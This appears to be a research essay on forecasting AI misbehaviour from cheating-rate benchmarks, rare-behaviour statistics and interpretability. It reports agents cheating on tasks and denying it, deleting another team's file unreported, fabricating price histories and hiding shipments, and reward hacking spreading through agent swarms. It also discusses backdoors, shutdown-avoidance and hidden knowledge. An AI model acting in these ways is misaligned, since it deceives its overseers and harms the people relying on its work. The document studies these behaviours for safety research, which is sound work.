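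Han and colleagues also told models to adopt a trait. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted which runs had the agreeable persona (a regression coefficient of 3.95), while sycophantic behaviour predicted it almost not at all (0.03). The result for sycophancy depended somewhat on the prompt's wording, since at least one of three versions had a significant effect. Persona prompts can have stronger effects on behaviour. The harmful ones in Lu and colleagues' tests usually succeeded, but they described a character who would obviously give the harmful answer, whereas a request to be agreeable does not tell a model how to respond to a moral dilemma.

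Models can also give unreliable accounts of what they have just done. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them sometimes broke the rules. CyberScoop reports that the models failed to acknowledge the cheating, and that fewer than half of them said it was wrong when a user challenged them. A questionnaire about honesty would be a poor substitute for checking the record of such a run.

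### Preferences that fit a single ranking

A model's choices may reveal more than its self-descriptions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a consistent system of values behind the answers. Preferences are coherent if they fit one ranking, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. With three outcomes, random answers would often be consistent, because six of the eight possible sets of answers fit a ranking. With five outcomes, only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets do, so random answers would be consistent about 12 per cent of the time.

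If a model's choices between pairs of outcomes are coherent, researchers can assign each outcome a utility, a number that measures how strongly the model favours it. A hundred utilities can then stand in for the 4,950 comparisons between a hundred outcomes, so researchers can forecast comparisons they never asked about. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent, emergent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data.

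Coherence among a model's choices is mainly evidence about those choices. A person can rank charities with perfect consistency and give to none of them. To show that utilities predict behaviour, researchers would have to estimate them from simple comparisons and then forecast what the same model does in the middle of a long task, where nobody presents the options as a choice. The poor record of the questionnaires gives some reason to expect that utilities will predict behaviour less accurately in such tasks than in the comparisons.

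### Changes of wording and company

Researchers can check whether a disposition holds up under small changes to the original task before asking whether it carries over to a new one. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which trait scores shifted substantially with the context or with randomness in the model's output. They also cite evidence that the effect of a persona prompt often fades over a long conversation. A score from one wording and one short exchange is like a single act in the psychologists' studies.

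Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, are sensitive to instructions too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and checked all 1,518 records for cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when instructed not to. Some of those increases may be chance, because each model attempted each task only once per prompt and a single extra cheat raised its rate by more than four percentage points. The overall drop is too large to be chance, so a cheating rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

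Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, using six models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

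Vaid also moved agents to a new problem with no record of anyone's earlier work. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Knowing an agent's recent experience would therefore improve a forecast. The difference came from that experience and not from a lasting trait of the model, since the same models behaved very differently depending on what they had seen. A rate measured on agents working alone could badly underestimate cheating in a team.

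### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

The widest recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. It covers 20 models and defines a model's cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios come from 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

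| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact place near the top of the table means little. But the gap between 4 and 63 per cent is far too large to be explained by chance.

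Whether such an average predicts behaviour in an unseen scenario depends on how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model with a rate of 62.8 per cent must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, even if it cheated in every run of those scenarios. Such a model is unlikely to behave well in most new scenarios of the same kind. A rate of 4 per cent, however, could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario or from one that always cheats in a single scenario and never in the other 24.

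Suppose we test both of these models on 25 new scenarios, five times each. The first has a 4 per cent chance of cheating in every run, so its chance of a clean record over all 125 runs is 0.6 per cent. The second always cheats in 4 per cent of possible scenarios, so the chance that none of those is among the 25 is 36 per cent, however often we repeat them. A low average is therefore least informative about failures that depend on the situation, and adding new scenarios reveals more of these failures than adding runs.

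Results from other tests suggest that models' rankings may carry over only in part. Faisal reports that the Gemini models, which did worse than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on cheating, were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. But that test measures resistance to an attacker, so it doesn't directly test the same disposition. A closer comparison is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Opus 5.5 made up price histories when bargaining with suppliers, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Grok's cheating rate on Gray Swan's scenarios is about twelve times that of Opus, yet both deceived suppliers. Grok may still have deceived them more often, since Andon Labs describes kinds of deception and not comparable rates.

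Cheating rates carry over even less well than rankings. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. On its cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Kouremetis found 33.0 per cent on similar tasks, and notes that an earlier audit of records from the same benchmark had found 0.3 per cent. The models, the rules and the thoroughness of the checks all differed, so none of these figures is a general cheating rate for current models.

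People also use such results to predict more serious misconduct when the stakes are higher. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this view. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is evidence that training a model to cheat can make it worse in other ways, but it doesn't establish that a model with a rate of 8 per cent is more dangerous in high-stakes work than one with 4 per cent. Higher stakes may change the incentive to cheat, the supervision and the model's response to both. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test.

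Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so researchers could test whether its averages predict behaviour in other environments. They could forecast each model's cheating rate in one environment from the other ten, and repeat this for all 11. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than assuming that every model cheats at the same average rate. Mukherjee and colleagues' forecasts passed a comparable test, but only for models fine-tuned to misbehave. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for agents trained in the ordinary way.

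### Forecasting one case in a million

Some behaviours are unacceptable even at a very low average rate. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million uses. It would do so about 1,000 times in a billion uses, but 1,000 random tests would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no cases, and a million tests would still have a 37 per cent chance of finding none. If N independent tests find no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/N. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit would still allow about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

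In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate a query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to that query shows a given behaviour. This is more informative than a single answer, which shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. Researchers can estimate p by sampling many answers or, for a specific output, by calculating that output's probability from the model. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still have a p of one in a million.

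Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest values of p, so the method forecasts how those values rise as the number of queries grows. It converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p does. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large n,

log(1/n) = a Q(n) + b,

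where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

The line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues at that rate:

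| Queries | Exponent | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on a large set of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, all written by another model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

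The researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the scores and used its average and spread to forecast the extremes. These forecasts were less accurate than those from the line through the ten highest scores, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. They underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line. The summary of typical behaviour predicted the worst cases poorly, even though it used more data.

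The method also worked on misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no instructions in the test set have yet made the misaligned choice the more likely one. On those questions, the errors were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the bell curve. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

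Many small probabilities can add up to a large risk even if no single query is very dangerous. If users send n queries and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a given behaviour, the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 queries is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues forecast this overall chance from 1,000 test queries, and their forecasts were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

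How well the method would handle the one-in-a-million behaviour depends on how the risk is spread across queries. If every query has a p of about one in a million, even a small test can detect it. If one query in a million always triggers the behaviour and the rest never do, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, leaving no trend to extend. The method assumes that the worst queries in use continue a pattern already visible in the test. A hidden cue like those Dubiński and colleagues studied would break that assumption if the test queries did not include it.

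The experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests spans six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking it would require billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users find new purposes for a model and attackers change their methods when one fails. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic after release, so that the data include new kinds of query as people start to send them.

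## The dispute over which level safety research should study

Jones and colleagues' method extends trends in test results, so it can't be used when those results contain no sign of a danger. Researchers then have to look inside the model for whatever would cause the failure, and they disagree about what to examine. Some want to understand individual neurons and the connections between them. Others think that broader patterns, such as activation directions and personas, predict behaviour better and take less effort to study.

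### The case for starting with high-level patterns

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that safety research should study the higher level. They criticise mechanistic interpretability for focusing on neurons and circuits (connected groups of components that perform a task). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called for more of this research. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a language model is a complex system, like the weather. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

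They also doubt that a short explanation exists. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. This is a good argument against explaining everything a model does in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining one behaviour, because most of the weights may have little to do with it.

Their evidence, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, is mainly a history of disappointing methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but in a 2020 test they barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to pick out one kind of sentence, but it picked out other kinds in a different set of texts. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that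 Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. Those components did worse after a slight change in the task's format.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons, as persona vectors do. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. But this similarity is an average, so removing a layer could leave ordinary answers intact and still change the response to one rare cue.

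They also object to mechanistic explanations on the grounds that a simplified account of a network loses the edge cases where risks often arise. This objection applies at least as strongly to their own approach, because a persona score simplifies far more than a list of neurons does and so probably loses more edge cases.

### What a macro variable has to achieve

Many AI researchers call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow. For example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent in a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that such a jump isn't sufficient evidence of emergence. In the paper's view, the network must also have formed new coarse-grained variables that make its behaviour easier to describe and predict. These variables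 must "screen off" the weights and activations, so that someone who knows the variables can predict the behaviour without those details.

Barnett and Seth's dynamical dependence measures how much lower-level detail improves predictions of a variable's future beyond what the variable's own past provides. Hoel suggests that causal emergence could help interpret networks, but this needs the same test because a high causal emergence score doesn't guarantee correct forecasts. Persona measures only partly meet this standard. For example, position on the Assistant Axis doesn't distinguish an angel persona from a more harmful demon persona.

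OthelloGPT, a language model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board that may be a macro variable. However, another team described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues find only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict legal moves.

The comparison with the weather may also be misleading. Physical systems such as gases consist of many simple, similar parts, so it rarely matters which molecule is where. But training adjusts each component of a language model individually, so merging components may discard important differences. Trained and evolved systems can still have good macro variables, but researchers have to find them and show that they work.

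Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, is more confident that the abilities of neural networks are emergent, and holds that nobody can derive a network's large-scale behaviour analytically from the activity of its neurons. Havlík cites a finding that changing a single weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training can alter the result as much as starting again with random weights. This sensitivity makes it hard to predict what a network will learn, but it doesn't show that a trained network can't be explained, because its weights have stopped changing.

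### The case for finer units

A macro relation can hold in every test and fail in a new situation, and a researcher who doesn't know what produces it can't predict when it will fail. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect an understanding of mechanisms to give greater assurance about behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that it matters which prompts researchers use to test their explanations, because mechanistic interpretability began partly as a way to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it.

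For years, the main obstacle was that individual neurons seemed to do several unrelated things. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still described them this way. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate the concepts.

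### New evidence about neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that both share. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The first and last seem unrelated to anyone who has not watched the neuron develop.

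Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90 per cent had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the theory a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. A job can also be broad, as in small versions of the image network, where a single neuron covers many kinds of car. Larger versions have neurons for specific cars.

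In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more technical study of another Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert modules, its average loss in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could judge with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, in a test that included random text. It could also write passages that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the texts used to produce them, unlike the early description of the BERT neuron.

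Averages can still hide exceptions that matter for safety. If the original loss was 3 bits per token, a rise of 2.9 per cent adds 0.087 bits. That could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or an extra 8.7 bits on one token in a hundred, which would make the correct token about 400 times less likely. The 95 per cent figure can also mislead. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether it fires or not, only about 2 per cent of the passages the judge flags would make the neuron fire. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. An auditor would particularly want to know about such rare modes.

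Past studies mostly examined what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what it adds to the model's output. They used a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the text is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, though the two inputs have little else in common.

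Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept roughly the same meaning. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. The 1 per cent figure covers only concepts added at the same moment, so a neuron could still add different concepts in different contexts. A technique based on words may also miss contributions that no word describes.

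### Readable parts and an unpredictable whole

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Describing 286,000 neurons in ten words each would take almost three million words for one token.

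The test also showed that Goodfire's result depends on which modules one counts. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active module untouched, and including it raises the share of active neurons their model keeps from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Even a perfect description of each part may not predict what the parts do together. For example, the state of one switch does not reveal whether an odd or even number of two switches are on. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Some specialists are more sceptical. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found Cammarata's work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

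### Features, probes and neurons on practical tasks

Practical tasks offer a more direct comparison. For detecting harmful requests, a common baseline is a linear probe, a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples. For activity h, its score is

score = w · h + b,

where w is the direction and b is a constant, and the probe flags a request if the score is above 0. A sparse autoencoder also finds directions, but without labels.

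Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, a probe, at detecting harmful intent. This is evidence against using them as detectors, but weaker evidence on the choice between coarse and fine descriptions, because a probe and an autoencoder feature each reduce the network's activity to a single number. The probe also has the advantage of being trained on examples of what to find, which researchers can't provide for a behaviour that nobody has seen.

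Researchers may be able to use neurons instead of autoencoder features for some tasks, without extra training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. Using neurons also avoids part of the problem with flexible maps, because the network defines the neurons and researchers have no map to adjust.

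Neurons have much the same weakness as autoencoders when used as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

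The results on hidden behaviour are a better argument for finer units. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, meaning behaviours that appear only after a particular cue, and others had emergent misalignment. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. But researchers had created these behaviours by fine-tuning, so the original model was available for comparison. If a behaviour arose during a model's main training, there might be no suitable earlier version.

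Shone and Dunlap also studied models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on tests of that knowledge, but most of the training methods appeared to hide it rather than remove it, and some seemed to work much like a backdoor. A test score is a macro variable, and here a low score would poorly predict what the model might reveal in other conditions.

Connections between components can mislead too. Turner and colleagues describe interference weights, which seem to connect two meaningful components but are useless or harmful to the model's performance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. An auditor who finds such a connection may not know whether it is a harmless by-product of training or part of a failure that only a very unusual input would trigger.

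### Choosing a level for each question

Two major interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's team, proposes working directly on practical problems and measuring progress with experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team would focus more on near-term safety work and on studying models at different levels of abstraction.

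Lindsey gives practical reasons for continuing to look inside models. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less useful because newer models can solve more problems without writing the reasoning down. Investigating misbehaviour also often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" or which details of the situation influenced it.

These needs suggest using macro variables to forecast averages and finer units to explain exceptions. A company that wants to know how often an agent will cheat next month can start with the agent's past cheating rate. An investigator who wants to know why the agent cheated on one task but not on a nearly identical one needs more detail. This division is sensible, but it leaves open whether researchers can use finer units to forecast exceptions, which is harder than explaining them afterwards.

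Researchers could test which level predicts misbehaviour better by giving two teams the same models, some with hidden triggers, and the same time, computing power and labelled data. One team would use past behaviour and macro variables such as persona scores, and the other would also study neurons and circuits. Both would then estimate the probability of misbehaviour for each prompt in a new set. If the extra detail didn't improve the forecasts, that would favour macro variables, because they would have screened off the detail, as Krakauer and colleagues require. If the detail revealed dangerous prompts of a kind that had caused no failures in testing, that would favour finer units.

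The researchers would have to score failures separately from ordinary prompts. If ten prompts out of 10,000 cause a failure, a forecaster who gives every prompt the average probability, 0.1 per cent, has an average log loss of 0.011 bits. Another forecaster picks out 20 prompts, including all ten failures, gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and correctly rules out failure on the rest. This forecaster's average loss is 0.002 bits, only 0.009 bits lower, but the loss on the ten failures falls from about 10 bits each to 1. The teams should also repeat the trial with failures that arose in ordinary training, since planted triggers may leave clearer traces in the neurons.
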